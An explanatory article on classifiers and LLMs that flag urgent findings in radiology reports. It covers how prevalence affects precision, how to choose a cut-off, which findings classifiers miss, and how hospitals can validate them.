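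The definition of "urgent" also affects the share of test reports that count as positive. Teams in Rotterdam and Tokyo both tested their software on reports without changing the proportion of urgent ones, yet the share of positive reports was 37 times higher in Rotterdam. The Dutch radiologists had applied a long list of findings from an outside source, whereas the Tokyo team counted a report as urgent only if a colleague had tagged it during routine work. Software also tends to do better with a short list of findings, because there are fewer ways to describe them.

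Recall also depends on whether researchers score each finding or each report. If a report contains three critical findings and the model lists two, its recall is 67% when researchers score each finding, as Talati and colleagues did, but 100% when they only check whether it flagged the report. GPT-4's recall might therefore have been higher than 86.9% if the team had scored whole reports.

*Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to find actionable incidental findings in reports of PET-CT scans, which are often used to see how far a cancer has spread. On one set of 250 reports, the model's F1 was 0.917 for deciding whether a report contained such a finding, but 0.754 for picking out the right sentences.

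Some researchers report accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. *Framework for Extracting Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (Mabotuwana, Hall and Cross, 2020) reported an accuracy of 91.4% on 327 sentences. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the proportion of urgent cases. In Tokyo, for example, software that never flagged anything would have been 99.1% accurate.

The classifiers' scores also depend on how consistently doctors label the reports. In the six-hospital Japanese study, the two doctors disagreed a lot at first, so the team gave them more sample reports and refined the instructions. Their agreement on the test set then reached a kappa of 0.913, compared with 0.70 in Rotterdam. Clearer instructions make labels more consistent, which can raise the software's score even if it is no better at understanding reports.

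### Detecting a recorded call

Software is better at finding notes of phone calls, at least when people write the rules. In their 2010 study of nonroutine communication, Lakhani and Langlotz repeatedly refined their rules and achieved a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 97.0%.

The Dutch classifier learned its rules from labelled reports. It did less well before the team added the missing words, with a recall of 84.1% and a precision of 78.7%. The test set contained so few recorded calls that the true recall could plausibly be from 71% to 92%.

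### Moving to another hospital, scan type or language

The PET-CT classifier did worse on 460 reports from an external dataset, where its F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.79 for whole reports and from 0.754 to 0.522 for sentences. One doctor had labelled the original reports and two had labelled the external ones, so some of the drop may reflect differences in what the doctors considered actionable.

The Japanese cancer rules generalised better to other hospitals. Their F1 was 0.927 on 150 reports from Osaka, where the team had developed them, and 0.873 on 750 reports from the five other hospitals. The team found no statistically significant difference, but with so few reports from Osaka, the confidence interval ranges from a slight improvement at the other hospitals to a drop of nearly 13 percentage points.

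Many of the false alarms at the other hospitals came from local writing habits. Some radiologists listed the patient's existing diagnoses at the top of the report, and the software treated an entry such as "squamous cell carcinoma" as a finding on the scan. The software scored noticeably lower at one hospital, where radiologists often mentioned cancer as a possibility they could not exclude, for example when they thought a nodule was probably left over from inflammation. The software put these reports in the top category, while the doctors labelled them "low actionable".

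When Talati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on reports from Stanford instead of Boston, its recall for true critical findings rose to 98.3% (57 of 58), while precision fell to 82.6%. The Stanford reports were all chest X-rays and more than half of the Boston sample was CT, so the type of scan, the hospital or both could explain these changes. Recall for known findings fell from 85.0% to 71.4%, but this is weak evidence of a real decline because the Stanford reports contained only 14 such findings.

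The Dutch results are more useful for comparing scan types, because all the reports came from one hospital. The classifier's AUC was 0.897 for CT, 0.874 for X-rays and 0.871 for ultrasound, but only 0.784 for MRI. The team suggests that there were too few MRI reports for training, and that the detail in these reports may obscure the actionable findings.

None of these studies tested the same trained classifier in two languages. A classifier that counts Dutch words must be retrained before it can process English reports, and even models pre-trained in the right language can lack medical vocabulary. The Tokyo team's BERT was pre-trained on Japanese Wikipedia and failed to recognise about 1% of the words in the reports, mostly medical abbreviations and uncommon characters. The cancer rules needed a purpose-built dictionary because there were too few resources for Japanese clinical terms.

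LLMs may make this easier, since many can handle several languages. The best of Umeno's four models was the one adapted to Japanese, which suggests that more training in the local language still helped. Talati and colleagues' results for GPT-4 come only from English reports at two American hospitals, so they don't show how well the same prompt would work in Dutch or Japanese.

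## What do precision and recall mean when urgent reports are rare?

Precision depends on how common urgent reports are, while recall does not. A classifier with 97% precision on a test set where half the reports are urgent could have only 35% precision in a hospital where about one report in 60 is urgent, even if it is just as good at telling urgent reports from non-urgent ones.

### From a balanced test set to a hospital

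Mabotuwana and colleagues estimated how common urgent reports are at University of Washington hospitals by running rule-based software on the reports of 1,210,858 exams from 2012 to 2014. The software searched for ten critical findings, including bleeding inside the skull, acute stroke, pneumothorax and pulmonary embolism, and found at least one in 1.6% of reports.

In Meng and colleagues' test, BERT caught about 196 of the 210 urgent reports and wrongly flagged about 6 of the other 215. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on 10,000 reports, of which 160 (1.6%) were urgent and 9,840 were not. It would then:

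- catch 149 urgent reports (160 × 196 ÷ 210)
- miss the other 11
- wrongly flag 275 ordinary reports (9,840 × 6 ÷ 215).

Its precision would be 149 ÷ (149 + 275), or 35%.

Umeno and colleagues' best model, Llama3 Elyza 8B, had almost the same recall as BERT, but based on ReachMD's figures, it wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary reports, compared with 3% for BERT. With 9,840 ordinary reports, it would raise about 980 false alarms, compared with about 300 for BERT.

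| | BERT (Meng and colleagues) | Llama3 Elyza 8B (Umeno and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the balanced test set | 97% | About 90% |
| Urgent reports caught, out of 160 | 149 | 149 |
| Urgent reports missed | 11 | 11 |
| Ordinary reports wrongly flagged, out of 9,840 | 275 | 1,004 |
| Projected precision | 35% | 13% |

Neither team published these projections, which are calculated from the teams' scores. They assume that each classifier's error rates would stay the same at another hospital with a different definition of "urgent", which may well be wrong. Meng's classifier learned to flag unexpected findings as well as critical ones, so in Washington it would probably flag lung nodules. Those flags would count as false alarms because nodules aren't among the ten findings.

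The BERT projection is also based on six wrongly flagged reports. The true share of ordinary reports that BERT flags could plausibly be from 1% to 6%, which would put its precision anywhere from 60% down to 20%. Llama wrongly flagged about nine reports, and the same calculation puts its precision between 24% and 8%.

The Washington hospitals produced about 1,100 reports a day, so 10,000 reports is about nine days' output. At the projected rates, staff there would get 16 or 17 correct flags a day from either classifier, plus about 30 false alarms from BERT or 111 from Llama.

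A simple formula links the two settings:

correct flags ÷ false flags = (urgent reports ÷ ordinary reports) × (recall ÷ share of ordinary reports flagged)

For BERT, the last bracket is 93.3 ÷ 2.8, or about 33. A balanced test set has one urgent report for each ordinary one, so BERT raises about 33 correct flags for every false one. At 1.6% prevalence, there are 61.5 ordinary reports for each urgent one, so BERT raises only about 0.54 correct flags for every false one.

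By the same formula, catching every urgent report would raise BERT's projected precision only from 35% to 37%, while flagging half as many ordinary reports would raise it to 52%.

By comparison, unflagged reports look very safe, since BERT's projected 11 misses amount to only about one in 900 of them. But this rate is low whenever urgent reports are rare, even if the software misses most urgent ones. Software that flagged nothing would be correct for 98.4% of reports and would miss all 160 urgent ones.

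### How rare are urgent reports?

The answer depends mainly on what counts as urgent. When the Dutch radiologists counted all three American categories, 32.5% of a random sample was actionable, about 20 times the share in Washington. The table shows what the two classifiers' precision would be at different prevalences, again assuming their error rates stayed the same.

| Reports | Share urgent or actionable | Projected precision, BERT | Projected precision, Llama |
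|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, all three American categories | 32.5% | 94% | 81% |
| Washington, CT only, ten critical findings | 6.3% | 69% | 38% |
| Washington, MRI only | 3.6% | 55% | 25% |
| Washington, all scans | 1.6% | 35% | 13% |
| Tokyo, CT reports that radiologists tagged | 0.87% | 23% | 7% |
| Washington, X-rays only | 0.3% | 9% | 3% |

The rarity of critical findings also depends on the type of scan. In Washington, CT made up 19% of exams but 72% of those with a critical finding, while X-rays made up 51% of exams and 9% of those with a critical finding. A hospital could therefore avoid many false alarms by using a classifier only on CT reports, but it would miss findings on other scans. More than half of the pneumothoraxes in Washington were on X-rays.

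The Washington figures are estimates from imperfect software. In a test on 327 sentences, it missed 15 of the 96 critical findings and wrongly counted 13 of the other 231 sentences as critical. It also skipped any report that did not contain the word "critical" or "acute", so it would have missed "new large pneumothorax" in a report with neither word. Mabotuwana and colleagues accept that their results may not show the true prevalence. A longer list of critical findings would also raise the measured prevalence.

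Different instructions to radiologists can change how many reports count as urgent, even for one type of scan. Nakamura and colleagues found that radiologists in Tokyo tagged only 0.41% of brain, head and neck CT reports, compared with 1.1% of body CT reports. In Washington, bleeding inside the skull was the most common critical finding, and software found most of these bleeds on CT. The Tokyo hospital asked radiologists to tag findings that the referring clinician would not expect, which probably left out many patients whose doctor had ordered the scan to look for a bleed. A hospital needs to count urgent reports under its own definition to predict how many false alarms it will have.

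### What happens in tests with realistic proportions?

Nakamura and colleagues' logistic regression classifier had a recall of 87.3% and a specificity of 87.2%. At Tokyo's prevalence of 0.87%, the formula gives a precision of 5.6%, which matches what the team measured. Precision was this low even though the classifier's AUC was 0.935.

This confirms the formula but doesn't show that error rates from a balanced test also hold in a hospital. Meng's error rates would give a precision of 23% at Tokyo's prevalence, about four times what any of the Tokyo classifiers achieved at the team's chosen cut-offs. So the 35% projection may be too high.

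LLM proofreading of radiology reports has the same problem. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 detected 84% of the interpretive errors and 89% of the factual errors that the researchers had inserted into head CT reports. The researchers then ran it on 10,000 unaltered reports that doctors had considered free of errors. It found 96 errors with a precision of 5%, which implies about 1,900 flags. The researchers judged 14% of the false alarms potentially useful.

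*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quoted the precision as 6%, or roughly 15 false alarms for each real error. The original abstract gave 5%, which would mean 19 false alarms for each real error.

The 2026 study also tested ways to reduce false alarms, using 1,000 reports and OpenAI's o3 model. With a single prompt for finding errors and removing false alarms, o3 flagged 191 reports, 12 of them correctly (6.3%). In the best version, a smaller model first extracted the findings and impression. Next, o3 listed possible errors and, with a separate prompt, checked each one against the whole report. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly (15.9%), and cost less to run.

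The study's second check removed more than half the false alarms without losing any of the errors the simpler version found, so a similar check could help a report classifier. But five in six flags were still wrong. Reviewers also read only the flagged reports, so the number of errors that no version flagged is unknown.

Precision can be high even when prevalence is low. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Errors appeared in 4.6% of the reports, and Qwen3 detected them with 90% precision, 99% recall and 99% specificity.

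Rounding the specificity can hide differences that change precision substantially. A specificity of exactly 99.0% would have given a precision of about 83%, so the published precision of 90% implies a specificity of nearly 99.5%. At Washington's prevalence of 1.6%, a report classifier with that implied specificity and the same sensitivity would have a precision of about 75%.

That level may be harder to reach when flagging urgent findings. Many of the errors in Kunming were plain mistakes, such as a wrong word or "left" instead of "right". Qwen3's precision was lower when it had to compare the findings with the impression, at 83% for omissions and 75% for contradictions. Deciding whether a finding needs a phone call takes at least as much judgement as that comparison.

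### Training with few urgent reports

Classifiers are also harder to train when urgent reports are rare. When Fukui, Harada and Nagatani cut the share of actionable reports in their training data to 2%, both of their models stopped working. They had tried several loss functions, which are formulas for measuring a model's errors during training, with ModernBERT. It scored best with the one that gave extra weight to errors on the rarer kind of report.

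The number of actionable reports in the training data probably matters more than their percentage. Nakamura and colleagues trained BERT on data with an even smaller share of actionable reports, but the data included 552 of them, and BERT still found most of the tagged reports in the test set.

Copying actionable reports in the training data is a poor substitute for finding more of them. When the Tokyo team included each one ten times, only one of its four methods clearly improved. The team thinks this is because copies contain no new information.

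A hospital can also collect urgent reports until they make up half of the training data, as Meng's team did. This helps the classifier learn to recognize them, but it makes the classifier's scores too high for everyday use, which matters when the hospital chooses a cut-off.

### Choosing a cut-off

In *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports*, raising the Dutch classifier's cut-off increased its precision from 64.7% to 74.5% but lowered its recall from 79.1% to 61.0%. On the 1,000 test reports, the higher cut-off would avoid about 68 false alarms but miss about 59 more actionable reports, so it is worth using only if missing an actionable report is hardly worse than a false alarm.

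When urgent reports are rarer, raising the cut-off avoids more false alarms for each urgent report it misses. If recall and specificity stayed the same across 10,000 reports, 1.6% of them urgent, the higher cut-off would avoid 984 false alarms and miss 29 more urgent reports. The hospital would then have to decide whether missing one urgent report is worse than about 34 false alarms.

It can also work out the best cut-off directly. Let *p* be the probability that a report is urgent, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the software flags the report, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that this is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the software doesn't flag it, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the cheaper option when

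*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm takes a radiologist one minute, and the hospital would spend eight hours of staff time to stop one urgent finding from going uncommunicated. Its radiologists already phone about nine in ten urgent findings without a prompt, so only about one in ten missed flags leaves a finding uncommunicated. Preventing a missed flag is therefore worth a tenth of eight hours on average, or 48 minutes. The cut-off probability for flagging a report should be 1 ÷ (1 + 48), or about 2%.

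A report with a 5% chance of being urgent is then worth flagging, because the expected loss is 0.95 minutes if the software flags it and 2.4 minutes if it doesn't. For a report with a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.99 minutes with a flag and 0.48 without one, so the software should not flag it. A hospital that put a higher value on preventing a missed finding would use a lower cut-off.

These probabilities have to reflect how common urgent reports are at the hospital. The classifier in the earlier softmax example gave a report a score of 0.88, which means odds of 7.4 to 1 that it is urgent. If half the training reports were urgent, those odds apply only where half of all reports are urgent. With 61.5 ordinary reports for each urgent one, the odds fall to 0.12 to 1, a probability of about 11%. By the same conversion, the hospital's 2% cut-off corresponds to a score of about 0.56, so staff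 who entered 0.02 as the cut-off score would get far more flags than they had planned for.

The right cut-off also depends on who gets the flag. A mistaken prompt before signing takes only seconds of the radiologist's time, so *C* is small and a low cut-off makes sense.

On a ward, a doctor or nurse may have to stop other work, find the report, check the patient's notes and ring the radiology department. If these steps took 12 minutes, the cut-off in the example would rise to 12 ÷ (12 + 48), or 20%. The hospital might reasonably accept more misses on the ward, especially if it also prompts the radiologist.

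An audit interrupts nobody, because the reviewer works through the reports in a batch. If software has already removed the reports that record a phone call, the remaining urgent findings are more likely to be ones that nobody communicated. Both are reasons for a low cut-off. But *M* now depends on how late the audit is, and it is close to zero for a brain bleed reviewed a month later.

In practice, the reviewer's time may determine how many reports the hospital selects. A reviewer with ten hours who needs two minutes per report can check 300, so the hospital could select the 300 with the highest scores.

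### How do people respond to false alarms?

Part of the cost of false alarms is the time radiologists spend checking them. In their study of proofreading, Kim and colleagues valued a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute, based on median US pay. If each flag took a minute to check, BERT's projected 275 false alarms in 10,000 reports would cost about $1,300, and Llama's 1,004 would cost about $4,800.

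Alert fatigue is harder to quantify. The cut-off rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but if people stop trusting the flags, each false alarm also makes them less likely to act on the next correct flag. Kim and colleagues write that too many alerts add to radiologists' workload and lead them to ignore later warnings, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves. Meng, Nakamura and the Dutch team could not measure alert fatigue in their tests of report classifiers because they used old reports and sent no flags to anyone.

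Singh and colleagues' study in Houston followed real alerts and found that clinicians left many of them unopened. Radiologists had sent these alerts after judging the scan abnormal and in need of action, so false alarms are unlikely to be the main explanation. Clinicians may have had too many messages, as the cardiologist in the HSIB case did. Better precision would mean fewer messages, but the Houston results suggest that some clinicians would still not respond.

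Even a modest loss of trust could cancel out the benefit of high recall. Suppose Llama caught 149 of 160 urgent reports, but clinicians were so used to false alarms that they ignored a quarter of its flags. They would act on about 112 urgent reports, or 70%. If they trusted a classifier with a higher cut-off and 80% recall enough to act on every flag, they would act on 128.

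## Which urgent findings do the classifiers miss?

Classifiers are more likely to miss an urgent finding when the radiologist describes it without recommending action. They also misread some cautious or negative wording, and they have trouble with long reports and probably with rare conditions.

### Findings reported without advice

Nakamura and colleagues divided the 236 tagged reports in their Tokyo test set by whether the radiologist had recommended follow-up imaging, further investigation or treatment. BERT found 96.8% of the 125 reports with a recommendation, missing four, but only 82.9% of the 111 without one, missing about 19.

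If a report says "5 cm mass in the left kidney, refer to urology", the advice gives the software a clue beyond the finding itself. The simpler models in Tokyo depended heavily on such clues. Phrases like "possibility of cancer", "investigation" and even "is actionable" had the most influence on their decisions. The recall of logistic regression fell from 96.0% for reports with a recommendation to 76.6% for those without one. Only BERT found three reports of an unexpected pneumothorax that contained neither advice nor emphatic wording, apparently because it had learned to associate the word "pneumothorax" with tagged reports.

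A recommendation also helps the referring clinician, so the software may fail on the same reports that a busy doctor overlooks. For example, the July 2017 report in HSIB's investigation described a possible lung mass but made no recommendation. The Tokyo results may overstate the software's performance on such reports, because a radiologist had recognised all 236 findings as actionable. A radiologist who doesn't realise that a finding is urgent will probably include fewer clues to its urgency in the report.

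### Cautious and negative wording

Software that removes negated findings sometimes removes real ones. Weng and colleagues adjusted NegEx's rules, tested it on roughly 2,100 important keywords and counted 87 errors. Judging from the published scores, in about 65 of these NegEx discarded a real finding, and in the other 22 or so it kept a finding that the radiologist had ruled out.

Cautious wording caused the most errors, 37. NegEx treats all keywords in a cautious sentence alike, whether or not the radiologist saw something. If a radiologist sees a possible gap in the dye in a lung artery and suggests another scan "to exclude embolism", there may well be a clot.

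Another 16 errors came from misjudging how far a negation extends. NegEx also didn't recognise the "No" in the numbered list item "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space before it, but that kind of error causes a false alarm, not a miss. ALBERT made only nine errors on the same task, and in five of them it discarded a real finding.

Cautious wording seems to be less of a problem for LLMs. Going by the percentages in *Out of the Box LLMs Flag Critical Radiology Findings*, GPT-4 missed two of 35 equivocal findings in the Boston reports, compared with 11 of 84 true ones. A finding also counted as missed if GPT-4 put it in the wrong category. Such an error could prevent an alert, for example if a hospital flags only true findings and GPT-4 lists a new bleed as equivocal.

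### New findings that look old

The Dutch classifier removes known findings crudely, so it would also remove the new embolism from "Known lung cancer, now with a pulmonary embolism". If the impression contains nothing else, the classifier has no words left to score.

Even software that interprets such sentences correctly can miss a finding that needs action, because the clinician may not know about a finding the radiologist calls "known". On the second scan of the man who fell off a ladder, the radiologist used that word for his lung nodule because it was in the earlier report. If nobody had acted on that report, a classifier that ignores known findings would miss a second chance to alert his clinician. To avoid this, the hospital would need to check for a follow-up scan, referral or appointment, since the wording of the new report doesn't show whether anyone acted on the old one.

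### Missing and overlong text

A classifier that relies on the impression can't flag a finding that the radiologist left out of it, and incomplete impressions seem to be fairly common. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, used the LLM DeepSeek-R1 to check 800 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Radiologists confirmed 117 of the errors it flagged. Of these, 56 were omissions (about one for every 14 reports), typically an abnormality described under findings but left out of the impression. Many would not have been urgent. In one example, the missing finding was a thickened sinus lining.

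Giving the classifier the whole report would close this gap, but longer text causes other errors. Most of BERT's mistakes at Dartmouth were in long impressions, though Meng and colleagues did not say how many of these mistakes were missed urgent reports.

The researchers suspect that BERT has difficulty connecting words that are far apart. They had set it up as for a single-sentence task, but gave it the whole impression as one sequence. If an impression lists nine harmless findings and then a torn aorta, most of the text points towards "not urgent". The researchers suggested first using NegEx to remove normal and negative findings, which would shorten the text but also introduce NegEx's errors.

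A commercial LLM provider's content filter can block a report completely, and it blocked two of the 125 in Talati and colleagues' test. At that rate, the Washington hospitals, with about 1,100 reports a day, would have 17 or 18 blocked daily. The true rate could be very different, because only two reports were blocked and all 125 came from intensive care patients. Providers generally design these filters to stop violent, sexual or self-harm content, so they may be more likely to block a report on a stab wound than one on a sprained ankle, and the blocked reports would then include some of the most urgent.

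### Rare conditions and MRI

Classifiers that learn from labelled reports have very few examples of some dangerous conditions. The Tokyo test set contained only four reports of a perforated stomach or bowel and two of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. If the training set had the same mix, BERT learned from about nine reports of perforation and five of hydrocephalus. The name of a rare condition may also be missing from BERT's vocabulary. BERT then replaces the word with a general marker for unknown text and can use only the rest of the report.

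An LLM has an advantage with rare conditions because it has learned from far more text, including descriptions of rare diseases. But Talati and colleagues' test provides little evidence on this, because their keyword search could easily have left out rare conditions. None of the main studies of report classifiers reports recall separately for rare conditions, so it is plausible but unproven that classifiers miss them more often.

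The evidence on MRI is a little better. The classifier in *Automatic detection of actionable findings and communication mentions in radiology reports* would score an ordinary MRI report higher than an actionable one about 22% of the time, compared with 10% for CT.

The detail in MRI reports may be part of the reason. A report on a patient's lower back might list small disc bulges at three levels and then say "large disc bulge at L5/S1, filling the spinal canal". The large bulge may be crushing the nerves to the bladder and legs, which can need surgery within hours, but nearly all the words used to describe it also appear in descriptions of harmless bulges. Qwen3 also did worse on MRI reports when Wang and colleagues used it to check reports for mistakes. It was wrong on 1.2% of MRI reports and 0.6% of CT reports, a difference the team linked to the greater length of MRI reports.

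### Findings that are missing from the report

Kim and colleagues divide a radiologist's work into detecting an abnormality on the images and documenting it. Software that checks text can only help with the documentation. If a radiologist overlooks a small bleed and writes "No intracranial haemorrhage", a good classifier will not flag the report. Anyone who labels the report from its text will count this as correct, so published recall figures exclude these patients.

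Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 reports that staff at a hospital in Wenzhou had modified. They excluded 3,117 of them because checking the error meant looking at the images again, because the radiologist had changed a mistaken diagnosis, or because the case was controversial. As a rough estimate, most corrections at that hospital may have involved problems that checking the text alone could not settle.

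A radiologist can also see the finding but document it wrongly. If voice recognition inserts "no" before "new haemorrhage", or the radiologist says "stable" instead of "progressive", even a perfect classifier will miss the finding. A hospital could try to catch such mistakes by having an LLM check the report first.

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four copies of each of 256 reports and inserted a different type of error into each copy. GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of the copies and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for CT and MRI.

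| Inserted error | Detected in CT reports | Detected in MRI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location, such as left instead of right | 81.7% | 49.0% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46.2% | 33.7% |
| Contradiction, such as "progressive" for a stable cancer | 88.5% | 71.2% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% |

Both models did worst on impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, which a radiologist would spot at once. Every test report contained an error, so a model that always answered "error" would have scored 100%, and the study gives no false alarm rate.

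The models also had no worked examples, and adding them can greatly improve detection. In a test by Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 detected 60.9% of 64 inserted errors from instructions alone, close to GPT-4.1's score. With six example reports added to the prompt, it detected 84.4%, and the number of omissions it caught rose from three out of 12 to all 12. On the 800 real emergency reports, 117 of its 207 flags were correct, but the team did not measure how many errors it missed there.

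DeepSeek-R1 also did well on real errors in Wenzhou, detecting 89% of 1,431. This figure may be slightly too high because Zhou and colleagues used the same model to help find errors for the reference standard, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions.

Qwen3 did even better in Kunming, with an overall recall of 99%. Omissions and contradictions are probably the most important errors for urgent communication, since a report that puts a finding on the wrong side of the body can still trigger a flag. Qwen3 detected 96% of omissions and 93% of contradictions. However, Wang and colleagues excluded emergency scans, so their results may not apply to hurried reports written at night.

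GPT-4.1's low score therefore seems to be due more to its basic prompt, its age and an unusual set of errors than to a general limit of LLMs. A good checker could restore some urgent findings to the impression before the classifier processes it.

### Which misses do most harm?

The expected harm from missing an urgent finding depends on how likely the software is to miss it, how likely it is that nobody else will act on it, and how much the delay would hurt the patient.

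The table compares a brain haemorrhage in an emergency patient with a possible cancer found by chance in someone about to go home. It combines invented miss rates for the software with results from the survey of American College of Radiology members. Far more of them said they would call about emergencies than about unexpected significant findings.

| | Brain haemorrhage | Possible cancer |
|---|---|---|
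| Software misses it (invented) | 10% | 25% |
| Radiologist does not call (survey) | 3% | 76% |
| No flag and no call, per 1,000 findings | 3 | 190 |

In Houston, 11 of the 92 patients whose results had no follow-up received a cancer diagnosis within nine months. At that rate, about 23 of the 190 patients would have cancer, so a missed haemorrhage would have to do nearly eight times as much harm as a missed cancer for the two to cause equal harm in total.

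Missed cancers probably do more harm in total than missed haemorrhages, even though a missed haemorrhage is usually worse for the individual patient. An untreated haemorrhage can kill within hours, while some cancers grow slowly and others are incurable by the time of the scan. But emergency patients have other protection, because a doctor will often look at the images before the report arrives and staff may notice if the patient becomes drowsy or confused. A patient sent home with a possible cancer may feel well for months and may never see the doctor who ordered the scan again. Possible cancers are also common. *Contextual Structured Reporting in Radiology* found that cancer was one of the two most frequent types of critical finding, along with infection or inflammation.

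The evidence for this ranking is uneven. The Dutch classifier generally gave higher scores to category 1 findings, which need communication within minutes, than to those in categories 2 and 3. At any cut-off, it was therefore less likely to miss a brain haemorrhage than a possible cancer. But the test set contained few category 1 reports, and the team did not publish recall for each category separately.

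The Tokyo results point slightly the other way. BERT found 92.7% of tagged reports about masses or nodules and 87.5% of the others, many of which concerned bleeding, clots or blocked arteries. Chance could explain that gap. BERT also found 20 of the 23 tagged reports on the brain, head and neck. The software's miss rates have little effect on the ranking anyway. If it missed 25% of haemorrhages too, about eight would have no flag and no call, compared with 190 possible cancers.

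Most of the difference comes from the phone calls, for which the evidence is indirect. The survey recorded what radiologists said they would do. The Houston study found far fewer lapses after a conversation, but its calls were mainly about emergencies. The calculation also assumes that the software's misses are unrelated to the radiologist's decision to call. If the software is more likely to miss findings that seem unremarkable, and radiologists are less likely to call about them, more patients of both kinds than calculated will have neither a flag nor a call.

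None of these studies of report classifiers followed the patients whose reports the software missed, so the harm from delay can only be inferred.

The ranking also depends on where the patient is. Suppose an older woman has a head scan after a fall, seems well and goes home before the radiologist reports a small bleed around the brain. She has the same urgent finding as the emergency patient, but nobody is watching her. If the radiologist doesn't call and the software misses the report, she may have only hours before the bleed becomes dangerous. This combination is probably rare, but worse than either case in the table.

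## How should a hospital test and monitor a classifier?

Hospitals need to test a classifier on their own reports, because published scores don't show how many urgent findings it will miss there. The test has to include reports that the software did not flag, which makes it slow. Hospitals also need to repeat parts of the test whenever the software or the reports change.

### What published studies leave out

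*The reporting quality of natural language processing studies* (Davidson, Poon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 164 studies from January 2015 to October 2019 in which software analysed radiology reports. Only 53.7% reported recall and 48.8% reported precision, although some had other aims, such as studying radiologists' vocabulary. About a third did not give the size of their test set. Only four were about identifying reports that needed urgent action, and another four were about alerts for incidental findings.

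*A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covered the same 164 studies. In 93 of them, the researchers did not clearly explain how they chose their sample, so a reader can't tell whether the precision would hold in a hospital. Few teams tested their software on data from elsewhere, though the two reviews give different counts. Casey and colleagues counted 10, while Davidson and colleagues counted 15 of the 139 studies they assessed on this point.

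Studies of LLMs in radiology often leave out details needed to repeat them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, and only 41.1% gave the full prompt. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, but only 22.8% of the studies reported how many times the question was asked. The share giving the full prompt was 51.6% before a reporting checklist for LLM research came out in July 2024 and 30.3% afterwards. A hospital that wants to copy a published LLM classifier will often not know which model version or prompt to use.

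### Writing the definition and labelling a sample

The hospital starts by writing down which findings are urgent, how quickly each needs communicating, and any size thresholds. It also needs a rule for findings that the clinician already knows about or expects. Radiologists and the doctors who receive the alerts should agree on this definition of urgency. If the definition is dated, the hospital can later tell which version a set of labels followed.

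Next, staff draw a random sample from all finished reports, spread over several weeks so that it includes nights, weekends and every type of scan. Choosing reports by keyword would be quicker but would leave out urgent findings described in unusual wording, which the software is also more likely to miss.

Two readers then label each report separately, without seeing the software's answer. They should have the doctor's order and the patient's earlier reports, and a third reader can settle disagreements. The original labels are worth keeping, since some of the software's apparent mistakes will be in reports the readers disagreed about.

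The hospital uses one set of labelled reports to choose the cut-off and another to test the classifier. If it used the same reports for both, the cut-off would suit those particular reports, and the measured recall would probably be too high. With an LLM, staff also have to fix the prompt and model version before the test, and run each report more than once to see whether the answer changes.

### How many reports does the test need?

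Suppose the hospital wants to show that recall is at least 95%. If recall were exactly 95%, the software would catch all of *n* urgent reports with a probability of 0.95^*n*. The hospital wants this probability to be below 5%, so that a perfect score is unlikely to be luck:

0.95^*n* < 0.05

*n* > log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

To show with 95% confidence that the software catches more than 95% of urgent reports, a hospital needs to test it on at least 59 of them. Even then it has to catch all 59, which software that catches exactly 95% would do with a probability of 0.0485 (0.95^59). At the 1.6% prevalence in Washington, a random sample needs about 3,700 reports (59 ÷ 0.016) to contain 59 urgent ones on average, and about 4,400 for a 90% chance of containing at least that many. If two readers each spent two minutes on a report, 3,700 reports would take them nearly 250 hours in total.

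Even a classifier with a true recall of 99% would fail this test about 45% of the time by missing at least one of the 59 reports. A hospital that wants to allow one miss needs 93 urgent reports, and a hospital that wants to allow two needs 124. It has to choose the number of reports beforehand, because adding reports until the result looks good makes the classifier more likely to pass by chance.

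The table applies the same standard to four published tests.

| Test | Urgent or actionable reports | Missed | Most misses that would still show 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umeno and colleagues, Llama3 Elyza 8B | About 88 | About 6 | 0 |
| Meng and colleagues, BERT | 210 | 14 | 5 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, BERT | 236 | About 22 | 6 |
| Dutch team, cut-off set for 80% specificity | 325 | About 68 | 9 |

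All four test sets had more than 59 urgent reports, which was enough to prove a recall of 95%, but the classifiers missed too many of them. A hospital that expects a recall of about 90% would do better to estimate it than to try to prove 95%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 138 urgent reports, or roughly 8,600 randomly selected reports at Washington's prevalence.

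A hospital that restricts the software to CT can test it on far fewer reports. In Washington, 6.3% of CT reports had a critical finding, so a sample of about 940 would contain 59 of them. The rate for X-rays was 0.3%, so the hospital would need nearly 20,000 X-ray reports to get the same number.

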